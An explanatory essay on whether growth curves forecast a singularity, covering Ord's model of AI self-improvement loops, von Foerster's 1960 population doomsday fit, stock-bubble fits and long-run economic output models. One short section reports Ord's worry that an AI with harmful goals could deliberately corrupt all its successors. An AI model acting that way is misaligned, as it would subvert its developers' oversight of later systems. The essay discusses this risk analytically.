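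The theorem can distinguish between processes whose loop times differ only slightly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth loop takes 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A, and there is no singularity. In another, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, and there is a singularity. With time in years, A becomes infinite in the second example after about 100.6 years. But a year before then, A has risen by only about 461, after some 10^200 loops. No physical process could run that many loops, so near the borderline the theorem is of little use for understanding real growth.

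### Why doubling time is the wrong measure

Doubling time combines how long a loop takes with how much it achieves. For the nth loop it is

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

A one-month loop that doubles A and a two-month loop that quadruples it have the same doubling time. In the example of monthly loops that add A², the doubling time falls from a month in the first loop to less than three days in the fifth because each loop contains more doublings, but the generation time stays at one month. Growth is super-exponential if the doubling time shrinks toward zero, but a singularity also requires the generation time to shrink toward zero.

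Ord therefore suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. He singles out pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and the later stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, takes decades, and designing better pre-training takes months. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that organises a model's work, in seconds. But changes this fast improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so an agent that kept rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model would probably soon run out of improvements.

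### An example with a floor on generation time

Suppose the first loop takes 12 months, each loop takes 20% less time than the one before, and each doubles A. The loop times add up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months, so A becomes infinite after five years. Now suppose no loop can take less than half a month.

| Loops completed | Rise in A | Months taken, no floor | Months taken, half-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
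| 5 | 32-fold | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| 15 | 32,768-fold | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion-fold | 59.9 | 65.4 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion-fold | 60.0 | 70.4 |

A half-month floor on loop time makes no difference for the first 15 loops, which take about 58 months. The 16th loop would take 0.42 months without the floor, but with it, that loop and every later one take half a month. Growth then becomes exponential, doubling every half month, and nothing unusual happens in month 60.

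After that, A still doubles every half month, which multiplies it by about 17 million in a year, whereas the first loop took a year to double it. If loops could not get shorter than three months, the acceleration would end after seven loops, or about 47 months, and A would then grow 16-fold a year. The minimum loop length therefore affects the final growth rate far more than the date when the acceleration ends.

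The final exponential growth also depends on every loop multiplying A by the same factor. If each loop added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If the gain per loop kept increasing more than in proportion to A, growth would remain super-exponential, though without a singularity. Ord finds a constant factor quite plausible but gives no measurements to support it.

### Ceilings and the phases of an explosion

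A floor on generation time can limit how fast A grows, but A itself can still grow without limit. To model a ceiling on A, Ord subtracts from the growth term f(A) a second term, g(A), which is very small at first and catches up with f(A) at the ceiling. The cubic drag term in the earlier example works like this. If A* is the ceiling, that equation becomes

dA/dt = kA²(1 − A/A*)

Suppose A starts out growing by 3% a year and the ceiling is 1,000 times its starting level. Without the ceiling, A would become infinite after 33.3 years. With it, A is halfway to the ceiling after 33.5 years, when its percentage growth rate peaks at 250 times the starting rate, and it then levels off. A forecast based on the simple hyperbola would wrongly predict that A becomes infinite, but it would get the date of the steepest rise almost right. The date would be less accurate if a generation-time floor limited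 growth instead.

Ord lists several possible ceilings on AI:

- Intelligence itself may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game that favoured the other side, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.
- Physical resources limit how much intelligence one place can support. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
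- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may get much less out of the same computing power than some other kind of program could.
- Training data leave out much that people know but cannot easily put into words, and much that depends on context.
- The first AI in the series may have flaws that stall progress before any of these limits matters.

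Some of these ceilings could be far lower than others. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end near perfect rationality, or that every explosion would end at the same level. The usual idea production function has no ceiling, because it assumes that ideas get smoothly harder to find but progress never stops. Ord regards the lack of a ceiling as a by-product of the formula. Slow-growing inputs elsewhere in the economy, dwindling natural resources or a deliberate pause could also end the growth earlier.

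If generation time has a minimum and A has a maximum, the explosion Ord describes happens in phases. At first, human researchers drive exponential growth. As AI does more of the research, the loops get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the loops reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A approaches its maximum and levels off. A super-exponential formula could fit only the accelerating phase, and a simple one would stop fitting before that phase ended, because the growth rate rises more slowly as the loops approach their minimum length.

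The machine-speed phase could be short or never happen. In the example with a half-month floor, it begins in month 58. Ignoring the gradual levelling off, it lasts about seven months if the ceiling on A is a billion times the starting level, and about two and a half months if the ceiling is a million times. If the ceiling is 1,000 times the starting level, A reaches it around month 54, when each loop still takes more than a month, so growth never reaches full machine speed.

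### Danger without a singularity

Ord argues that self-improving AI could be dangerous even without a singularity. AI capabilities could advance faster than safety research, and faster than companies can deliberate or society can respond. Larger jumps between successive models would leave less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. An AI with harmful goals could also deliberately corrupt all its successors.

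Fast growth also makes a small lead more valuable. When A doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead of a rival has an A about 19% higher. When A doubles every half month, the same lead makes its A 64 times as high as the rival's. Ord thinks this would make one developer more likely to win everything. If a company released a model every six months, its A would rise by about 41% between releases at the slower pace and 4,096-fold at the faster one.

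Growth can cause these problems without reaching machine speed. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would never become infinite, but after a year it would be about 310 times its starting level.

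## Population and stock prices fitted to a singular date

The best-known singular date for a real quantity is Friday 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that world population would become infinite at about that time if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has passed, and the population is about 8.2 billion. But the formula stayed close to the real figures for more than thirty years after publication, so it is a good test of how far a close fit can be trusted.

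### A population that cooperates

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, modelled population growth with two students, starting from the birth rate minus the death rate. In models of animal populations, this difference usually shrinks as numbers rise, because individuals compete for food and predators find them more easily. The result is an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

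Von Foerster and colleagues thought human populations might follow a different rule because people can communicate. Creatures that cannot form coalitions compete in a game with many players, while people can join together until the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, so the growth rate would rise with the population, N. They assumed that it rises as a power of N, which gives dN/dt = kN^p with p above 1.

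They fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The error ranges were ±5.5 years for the date, ±14 billion for the constant of 179 billion, and ±0.009 for the exponent. A typical population estimate differed from the curve by about 7%. An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to p = 2.01, so the curve is almost exactly the simple hyperbola. On this curve, the population in 1960 would have taken about 34 years to double, which is about half the time then left before the singular date.

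The exact day was partly a joke. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so 2026.87 could have meant any of several days in mid-November. The 13th was a Friday, and NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) notes that it would also have been von Foerster's 115th birthday.

One of von Foerster and colleagues' two arguments for trusting the date was that they needed to extend the record by only 4%. The extension is that short in years, but the formula's population doubles only about five times between the year 0 and 1960, and an unlimited number of times in the next 67 years. The early part of the record is also very uncertain. The formula gives about 95 million people in the year 0, whereas Johansen and Sornette, whose fits are discussed below, estimate about 300 million.

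They also argued that predictions of the date would have improved over the centuries. With the population figures of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years. Most of this improvement comes from the date getting closer, because the error as a share of the time left fell only from about a quarter for Charlemagne to about 15% for them.

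### The critics and the replies

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. He wanted to show that a population whose growth keeps accelerating is heading for trouble, however good its farming. His paper predicted that technology would keep feeding everyone, and that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving. Under its formula, such crowding would come very late, with about 62 trillion people one day before the singular time and a little over two square metres of land for each.

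The paper's remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to control births. In 1960, this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) quotes the words "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" from these letters. The published replies defended the mathematics and the conclusion. They appeared under all three authors' names, but MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* uses von Foerster's archive to show that von Foerster wrote them alone. He drafted a scathing answer to one letter before the journal told him that the letter's writer had been joking.

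The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that one of the demographers' objections was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The real limit is much tighter, because women of childbearing age make up only about a quarter of the population. If each had a child every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate four years before its singular date, when it gives a population of about 45 billion. The objection therefore rules out an infinite population but not one several times the present size, and it does not explain why the real population stopped following the curve three decades early.

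Harold Dorn, another critic, wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. Population totals did not show the formula to be unreliable until the 1990s.

### Population leaves the curve

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Formula (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Late 2022 | 8.0 | 45 |
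| 2025 | 8.2 | 131 |

For about three decades, the formula's population estimates were too low. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports that the economist Javier Birchenall found the formula still did better than conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. SciTechDaily says population fell below the formula's curve in about 1993, but *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) puts it still slightly above the curve in 1994. By 2025, the formula's estimate was 16 times the actual population.

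Population growth fell below the formula's rate well before population itself fell below the curve. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.7% in the formula. Between 1974 and 1987, it grew by 1.7% a year, compared with 2.2% in the formula, and from then until 1999 the figures were about 1.5% and 3%. The growth rate had stopped rising by about 1970, but population was so far above the curve that it took another two decades to fall below it.

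The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026) that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Cohen puts the peak in the population growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of von Foerster's paper.

The acceleration had come mainly from falling death rates. Better nutrition, sanitation and an understanding of germs kept more children alive, while the number of births per woman did not rise much. Falling death rates can raise population growth only as far as the birth rate. In 1960, there were about 35 births a year for every thousand people, so the population would have grown by 3.5% a year if nobody had died. The growth rate given by the formula passes 3.5% in 1998. Staying on the curve after that would have required birth rates above their 1960 level,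 even with no deaths.

Instead, the world's birth rate fell to slightly less than half its 1960 level. Parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive. Women gained education, paid work and contraception, and families moved from farms, where children are useful labour, to cities, where they cost more than they bring in. The demographer Dean Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without China's one-child policy or India's forced sterilisations. The fall was in effect what von Foerster had recommended, but it came mostly from the separate decisions of families and not from a control mechanism. The latest United Nations projections, cited in Cuthbertson's *A 1960 study predicted the world will end today* (2026), have population peaking at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

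This kind of failure came from a change in the feedback itself, unlike the limits in the previous section. Food and room had not run out, and population was growing far more slowly than human reproduction allows. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that better living conditions would always mean more surviving children, but this stopped being true when parents used their growing wealth in other ways. Birchenall makes a similar point about treating the conditions of one period as permanent. Someone in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

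### A later date from the same record

Forty years after the first forecast, Johansen and Sornette made another using more kinds of data. They used United Nations estimates of population from the year 0 to 1998, a series for world output over the same period, and several stock indices. The longest index was the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which measures the share prices of large American companies. Other researchers had extended it back from 1896 to 1790.

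They first checked whether growth was faster than exponential. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, an exponential is a straight line, and all their series curved upward. Next, they chose a singular date and plotted the logarithm of each series against the logarithm of the time left. Growth with a singularity on that date should give a straight line. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and all three gave acceptable lines. Choosing a later date improved the match to recent centuries but worsened the match to earlier centuries.

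With the date estimated from the data, a simple power law put the population singularity in 2078 and implied that population was growing by about 2.4% a year in 1998. But the United Nations figures quoted alongside the fit show population rising from 5 billion in 1987 to 6 billion in 1999, or about 1.5% a year. A curve can pass close to the most recent totals even when its slope there is badly wrong.

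Johansen and Sornette added log-periodic oscillations to narrow down the date. These are waves around the main trend that get shorter as the singular time approaches. In the fit to population, the time remaining shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from each peak to the next. If one peak comes 200 years before the singular time, the next ones come about 74, 27 and 10 years before it. The waves are called log-periodic because their peaks are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the time left. Johansen and Sornette note that similar waves appear in materials about to break and in calculations of how black holes form, and they expected the fluctuations in human history to have the same pattern.

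The waves were only about 5 to 10% of the trend, but they cut the typical error of the fit to about a quarter. The best fit now put the singularity in 2056. To test how stable this date was, Johansen and Sornette removed points from the beginning or end of the record, or added the estimate for 1999, and fitted the curve again. Seven of the eight versions gave dates within ten years of 2052, their main estimate.

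That ten-year range understates the uncertainty. It leaves out the fit to the record ending in 1970, which gave a clearly different answer, and two fits to the full record: a second log-periodic solution with a date of 2079 and the simple power law, which gave 2078. The log-periodic formula, which adds waves to the power law, has seven adjustable numbers instead of four, so it was almost certain to fit more closely. By my calculation from the published figures, the record covers fewer than four waves, and over a third of that stretch relies on four population estimates, for the years 0, 1000, 1250 and 1500.

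Johansen and Sornette also acknowledge that all population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so part of the pattern could come from how historians built the series.

The fitted date has also tended to move later as new data arrived. Figures up to the 1950s gave 2027, and figures up to 1998 gave dates from the 2050s to the 2070s. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page that lets readers adjust the original formula by hand, suggests that a date around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also looks reasonable. Each later date goes with a lower growth exponent p, because the curve has to fit a population whose growth is no longer speeding up. Willms added the data since 1960 and concluded that the data no longer support a singularity. He instead used curves that level off at a maximum population.

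### The Dow Jones forecast

Johansen and Sornette's best fit to 210 years of monthly Dow prices put the singularity in 2053. This was close to the date they got from population, and they took the agreement as strong support for their hypothesis.

But the two fits describe different kinds of growth. For output and stock prices, Johansen and Sornette fitted the logarithm of the series, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. For population, they fitted the number of people itself. In the final Dow fit, the index reaches a finite peak in 2053, and only its growth rate becomes infinite. They rejected all but five of the candidate fits because the numbers describing the trend and waves fell outside ranges based partly on earlier crashes.

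On the fitted curve, the Dow would rise from about 11,000 at the beginning of 2000 to 36,000–40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The real index stayed below 31,000 until the end of 2020. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it ended 2025 at about 48,000, less than half the level forecast for 2026.

Steady exponential growth would have predicted the Dow better than the singular curve did. Over the twentieth century, the Dow rose from about 66 to about 11,500, or 5.3% a year. Continuing at that rate from the end of 1999, it would have reached 36,000 in early 2022 and 40,000 in early 2024, within a few months of the real dates. The match is this close partly by luck, since share prices fluctuate a lot. Still, 25 years of new data show no sign of the acceleration that the singular curve required. Johansen and Sornette had warned that their extrapolation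 would become unreliable close to 2053, but it was already too high more than thirty years earlier.

### Carbon dioxide slows down later

Hüsler and Sornette (2014), in *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics*, compared exponential and singular curves for population and atmospheric carbon dioxide. They found that population grew super-exponentially until the mid-1960s. Growth then slowed, and in the last decade of their data seemed to be settling into an exponential of about 1% a year.

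Carbon dioxide growth kept accelerating until 1990, about 25 years longer than population growth, and then slowed to about 2% a year. That figure must refer to the excess over the pre-industrial level, because the total concentration was rising by only about 0.5% a year. Hüsler and Sornette model population, capital and technology as a linked system, using carbon dioxide emissions as a proxy for technology. A slowdown in one part of such a system should eventually slow the rest, which is consistent with carbon dioxide slowing after population. But two turning points are too few to establish the link, and changes in energy use could also have slowed the rise in carbon dioxide.

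The study is more cautious than the earlier forecasts because it treats singular growth as a phase that ends. It also distinguishes slower growth from a return to earlier levels. Carbon dioxide kept rising after the acceleration stopped, and returning to the 1990 level would require a negative growth rate.

### Bubbles and crashes

Johansen and Sornette had developed log-periodic curves for stock market bubbles, a much shorter kind of growth that lasts one to eight years. In a bubble, rising prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. Investors may know a crash is coming and still hold their shares if prices rise fast enough to pay them for the risk. As the risk increases, prices have to rise even faster, which can produce a curve with a singular time.

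In this theory, a crash is most likely at the singular time, but it can come earlier, and the bubble can also end without one. The fitted price usually reaches a finite peak, where its slope becomes infinite, as in the fit to the Dow. Unlike a population, a share price can fall by a fifth in a day, so the feedback can end abruptly.

Johansen and Sornette list the crashes of October 1929 and October 1987, the Hong Kong crashes of 1994 and 1997 and the fall of the Nasdaq index in April 2000 among the cases that fit the pattern. They also include what they call a correction of the dollar against the yen and the Canadian dollar, which began in 1998, and 21 examples from Latin America and Asia, some of which were severe corrections rather than crashes. These examples show that the curve can describe many bubbles after they have ended, but not how often it appears without a crash, which an investor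 would need to know before acting on a warning.

Forecasts published in advance have a mixed record. In July 2009, Sornette's research group warned that a bubble in Chinese shares would most likely end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index rose until 4 August, then lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month, so the warning was useful, though slightly early. In 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had fitted log-periodic waves to the falling American market and forecast a rally into early 2003, followed by a severe decline lasting into 2004. Instead, the S&P 500 rose by about a quarter in 2003.

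Other researchers have questioned whether the waves are real. The economist James Feigenbaum reported in 2001 that the log-periodic pattern before the crash of October 1987 was not statistically significant once he left out the final year of data. That is a serious problem for forecasting, because a useful warning must come before the end of the record. David Brée and Nathan Joseph later tested the method on 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. Only seven had fitted values within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette had given for a bubble about to crash. Brée and Joseph found that the method could have predicted the large fall of 2008, but they rejected the explanation of bubbles behind it.

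## The long record of world output

Population and stock prices stopped following the curves fitted to them, but a curve can fail even when the mechanism behind it was real. Economists have proposed that a feedback loop caused the long acceleration of growth. More people have more ideas, better technology supports more people, and the larger population has still more ideas. If this loop drove growth for most of history and stopped only because families began having fewer children, something other than population growth might restart it. If growth instead jumped once or twice between fairly steady rates, the historical record is much weaker evidence for a future singularity.

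### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the loop into a model. Inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and all of its members can use them. Kremer therefore made the percentage growth rate of technology, A, proportional to population, N:

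(1/A) dA/dt = δN

The other half of the model comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it has used up any gain in living standards. With a fixed amount of land, output is AN^α, where α is below 1, so income per person falls as the land gets more crowded. If α is 2/3 and income always returns to subsistence, population varies as the cube of technology. A 1% improvement in technology then supports 3% more people. Combining the two halves gives

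(1/N) dN/dt = δN/(1 − α)

The growth exponent p is 2, as in the hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues had fitted 33 years earlier.

The loop can run away even when ideas get harder to find. Suppose technology follows Jones's idea production function, with λ for duplicated research and β for the growing difficulty of new ideas. Population then has a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − (1 − α)β

With α at 2/3, only a third of β counts, because each improvement in technology increases the population more than proportionally. If λ and β are both 1, p is about 1.67. AI software on fixed hardware has an exponent of 1 + λ − β, which is 1 for the same values. So the historical loop could have led to a singularity under conditions in which a software loop would not.

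Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In his main regression, each extra billion people is associated with about 0.5 percentage points more annual population growth, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Growth fell to zero or below in the centuries of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death, and again during the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of China's Ming dynasty.

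The table groups his figures into longer periods. The last column shows growth divided by population, adjusted for the rise in population within each period. If growth were exactly proportional to population, this column would have the same number in every row.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 | 0.004% | 1.0% |
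| 5000–1000 BC | 5 | 0.06% | 4.5% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.3% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

From 1500 the last column hardly changes, although population rose more than 12-fold. Before 1500 the column varies by a factor of about 20. Kremer argues that the acceleration began much earlier, because growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600. But the first average is low because it includes five thousand years of almost no growth at the start. From 5000 BC to the year 1, population grew by about 0.07% a year, the same as in the following 1,600 years, although it was 34 times larger in the year 1 than in 5000 BC.

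### Regions cut off after the ice age

Kremer's second test compares isolated regions, so it does not depend on the shape of the world curve. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea flooded land bridges and left several populations with almost no contact with each other. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the largest regions had the most people and should have advanced fastest. By about 1500, when Europeans had reached the Americas, the regions differed enormously in both technology and population density.

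| Region | Land area (km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 million | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several Australian tools and had lost the ability to make tools from bone. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of this exact order would be 1 in 120.

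The test is good evidence that isolated groups advance faster when they are larger, although larger land areas may also have helped in other ways, such as by having more wild plants and animals to domesticate. It is weaker evidence for the exact equation. When Kremer adjusted the model to match population density in the Old World, it predicted less than a sixth of the density he estimated for the Americas. The effect of population on growth also had to be more than six times as strong as in his regression.

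None of this implies that populous countries grow faster than small ones today. Ideas cross borders, so Belgium can use technology invented elsewhere.

### How the loop broke

In the full version of Kremer's model, population does not explode, because there is a limit to how fast people can reproduce. Once technology improves faster than population can respond, income per person rises above subsistence. Extra income at first speeds up population growth, but beyond a certain level it lowers births, as it did when population left von Foerster's curve. Population growth then slows, while technology and income keep growing.

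The loop itself therefore produces the slowdown. However, Kremer was writing after population growth had peaked and chose the relation between income and births with that in mind, so the model explains the slowdown after the fact rather than predicting it.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates the break to about 1880, when higher output stopped leading to more people. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Davidson, much like Jones, attributes this steady rate to growth in the number of researchers. He suggests that AI could restart the loop by allowing output to be turned into more researchers again.

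### Random shocks and a median date of 2047

World output is a better series than population for testing whether the acceleration continued after the break, because income kept rising as birth rates fell. The economist David Roodman studied it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. His series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, or four million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars.

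A power law with a singular time in 2047 fits the series closely. On the fitted line, output reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. These figures imply a growth exponent of about 1.56, lower than Kremer's 2 but well above 1.

A smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and a shock in one century affects growth in every later century. Roodman therefore added random shocks at every moment, using mathematics that economists had developed to price financial options. In the simple equation for output Y, the quantity 1/Y^(p−1) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singular time. With shocks, it fluctuates as it falls, so it could reach zero at a range of dates.

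Simulations that start in 10,000 BCE vary widely. Among the first 20 simulated histories, one exploded before 3000 BCE and others had not exploded by the year 5000. Across 10,000 runs, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated values, and the median date of explosion was 1527. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69.

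That tiny probability holds only if the model is right, and Roodman's test suggests that it is not. For each of 14 dates, he fitted the model to earlier data only and checked where real output fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly across the percentiles. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four results since 1990 were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicted, while recent growth has been slower and steadier.

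World output has recently grown more slowly than the fitted line. For 2019, the line gives output of about $80 trillion, close to the actual figure, but growth of more than 6% a year. Actual output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. If it has grown by 3% a year since 2019, it is now about $90 trillion, compared with almost $140 trillion on the line. Even if the acceleration resumed today from 3% growth, with the same exponent, the singular time would be about 60 years away, in the 2080s, more than 20 years after the end of Roodman's 95% range.

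### An economy that can explode or collapse

Roodman also asked whether the power law has any basis in ordinary growth theory. In the standard model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, the economy reinvests part of its output in capital, but technology improves at a fixed rate set outside the model, which keeps long-run growth steady. But societies also spend part of their output on research, and richer ones can spend more.

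Roodman gives an example of what changes when an economy also invests output in technology. The economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so each input rises from 2 units to 6 and output rises to 36. A third generation takes output to 1,764, so output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

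In smooth versions of this model, the inputs either become infinite in finite time or decay toward zero. Roodman found that explosion was the usual result under broadly plausible assumptions, and could happen even if ideas were getting harder to find. Steady growth required an important input that grew at a rate that did not depend on the rest of the economy.

He then added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. In his simulation, the gradual build-up of resources made the take-off happen a thousand years earlier. The take-off then used up resources faster than they could recover, and both resources and output fell. A history of accelerating growth could therefore precede either an explosion or a collapse.

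Roodman kept the damage per unit of output constant, so nobody in the simulation switches to cleaner energy or protects a resource that is running out. The collapse is therefore not a forecast. He concludes more generally that economies with this kind of feedback are unstable. The claim depends on the feedback still operating, and the slow, steady growth of recent decades is evidence that it has weakened.

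### A few growth modes, each much faster than the last

The economist Robin Hanson thought the record looked more like a few periods of exponential growth than one accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled world output over two million years. His preferred fit in the May 2000 revision has three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes.

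| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

Each mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson combined them with a formula in which a new mode can replace the old one or work alongside it. Farming competed with hunting for land and workers, and the fitted transition between them is sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools. The fitted transition from farming to industry is so gradual that, in the model, the industrial mode overtakes the farming one only in 2020.

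Hanson's three modes miss the data by 1.7% on average, whereas the best hyperbola misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. However, the modes have more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier. Another version, a sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well. Its modes double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, but Hanson could find no clear historical meaning for the 58-year one.

Hanson imagined a next mode whose growth rate would exceed industry's by about as much as earlier modes' rates had exceeded their predecessors'. World output would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At the slower rate, it would grow almost seven million-fold in a year. In his illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He doubted that such growth could last more than a few decades before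 meeting physical limits.

The date is far less certain than the picture suggests. Hanson's estimates put the next transition in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, depending on which past mode he used as a guide and how he measured its length. His forecast of the doubling time also changed, from between one month and four years in a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, to days in the abstract of a later version. Small changes in the fit have large effects on the forecast because there are only two past transitions between economic modes to learn from.

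Hanson checked his method by fitting the data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. The four-exponential version predicted 35-fold growth and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold, while actual growth was 37-fold. Growth since he wrote has not accelerated as the three-mode version and Roodman's power law both predicted. Under the three-mode version, if industry and farming contributed equally in 2020, output should have been growing by about 5.5% a year, well above the 3.7% average from 2000 to 2019.

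### Cities that need innovations ever faster

Bettencourt, West and colleagues proposed a different combination of smooth growth and sudden change in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). They found that a city with twice the population of another typically has less than twice the roads and cables, but more than twice the total wages and inventions. In American cities, total wages varied roughly as population to the power 1.12, and new patents to the power 1.27. People in larger cities therefore earn and invent more on average.

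They then supposed that a city uses its resources partly to maintain its existing population and partly to grow:

dN/dt = aN^p − bN

The coefficient a measures how much the city produces, and b measures the resources needed to maintain each person. If p is above 1 and the first term starts out larger than the second, population becomes infinite in finite time. Because resources are limited, the city would stagnate or collapse before then, unless a major innovation changed a and b and started a new cycle of growth.

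Each innovation postpones the singularity, but the next has to come sooner. When maintenance costs are small, the time left in a cycle is proportional to 1/N^(p−1), and every new cycle starts with a larger city. Suppose p is 1.15, the first cycle lasts 50 years and the city grows tenfold in each cycle. The next three cycles then last 35, 25 and 18 years. Infinitely many cycles would fit into about 170 years, so the innovations themselves would approach a singular date. This could be avoided only if the innovations also slowed the growth that followed.

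The exponents come from comparing many cities at one time, which does not show what happens to a single city as it grows. Large cities may attract people who would earn more anywhere. Most of the exponents are also so close to 1 that a small error would greatly change the predicted date of the singularity. City data support the idea that people are more productive together, but they are weak evidence for a sequence of approaching singularities.

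### How much of the record is guesswork

All the fits to world output depend on estimates that become very uncertain before modern times. Censuses survive from ancient Rome and China, but for most places historians have to infer population from archaeology and other indirect evidence. Many of the figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Roodman quotes their half-joking admission that they occasionally made numbers up.

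Different data sets are not much of a check on one another because they share sources. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones's atlas. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces two other well-known series to the same atlas. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on it for the period before 1500, and DeLong (1998), whose output estimates Hanson used, built on Kremer's population figures.

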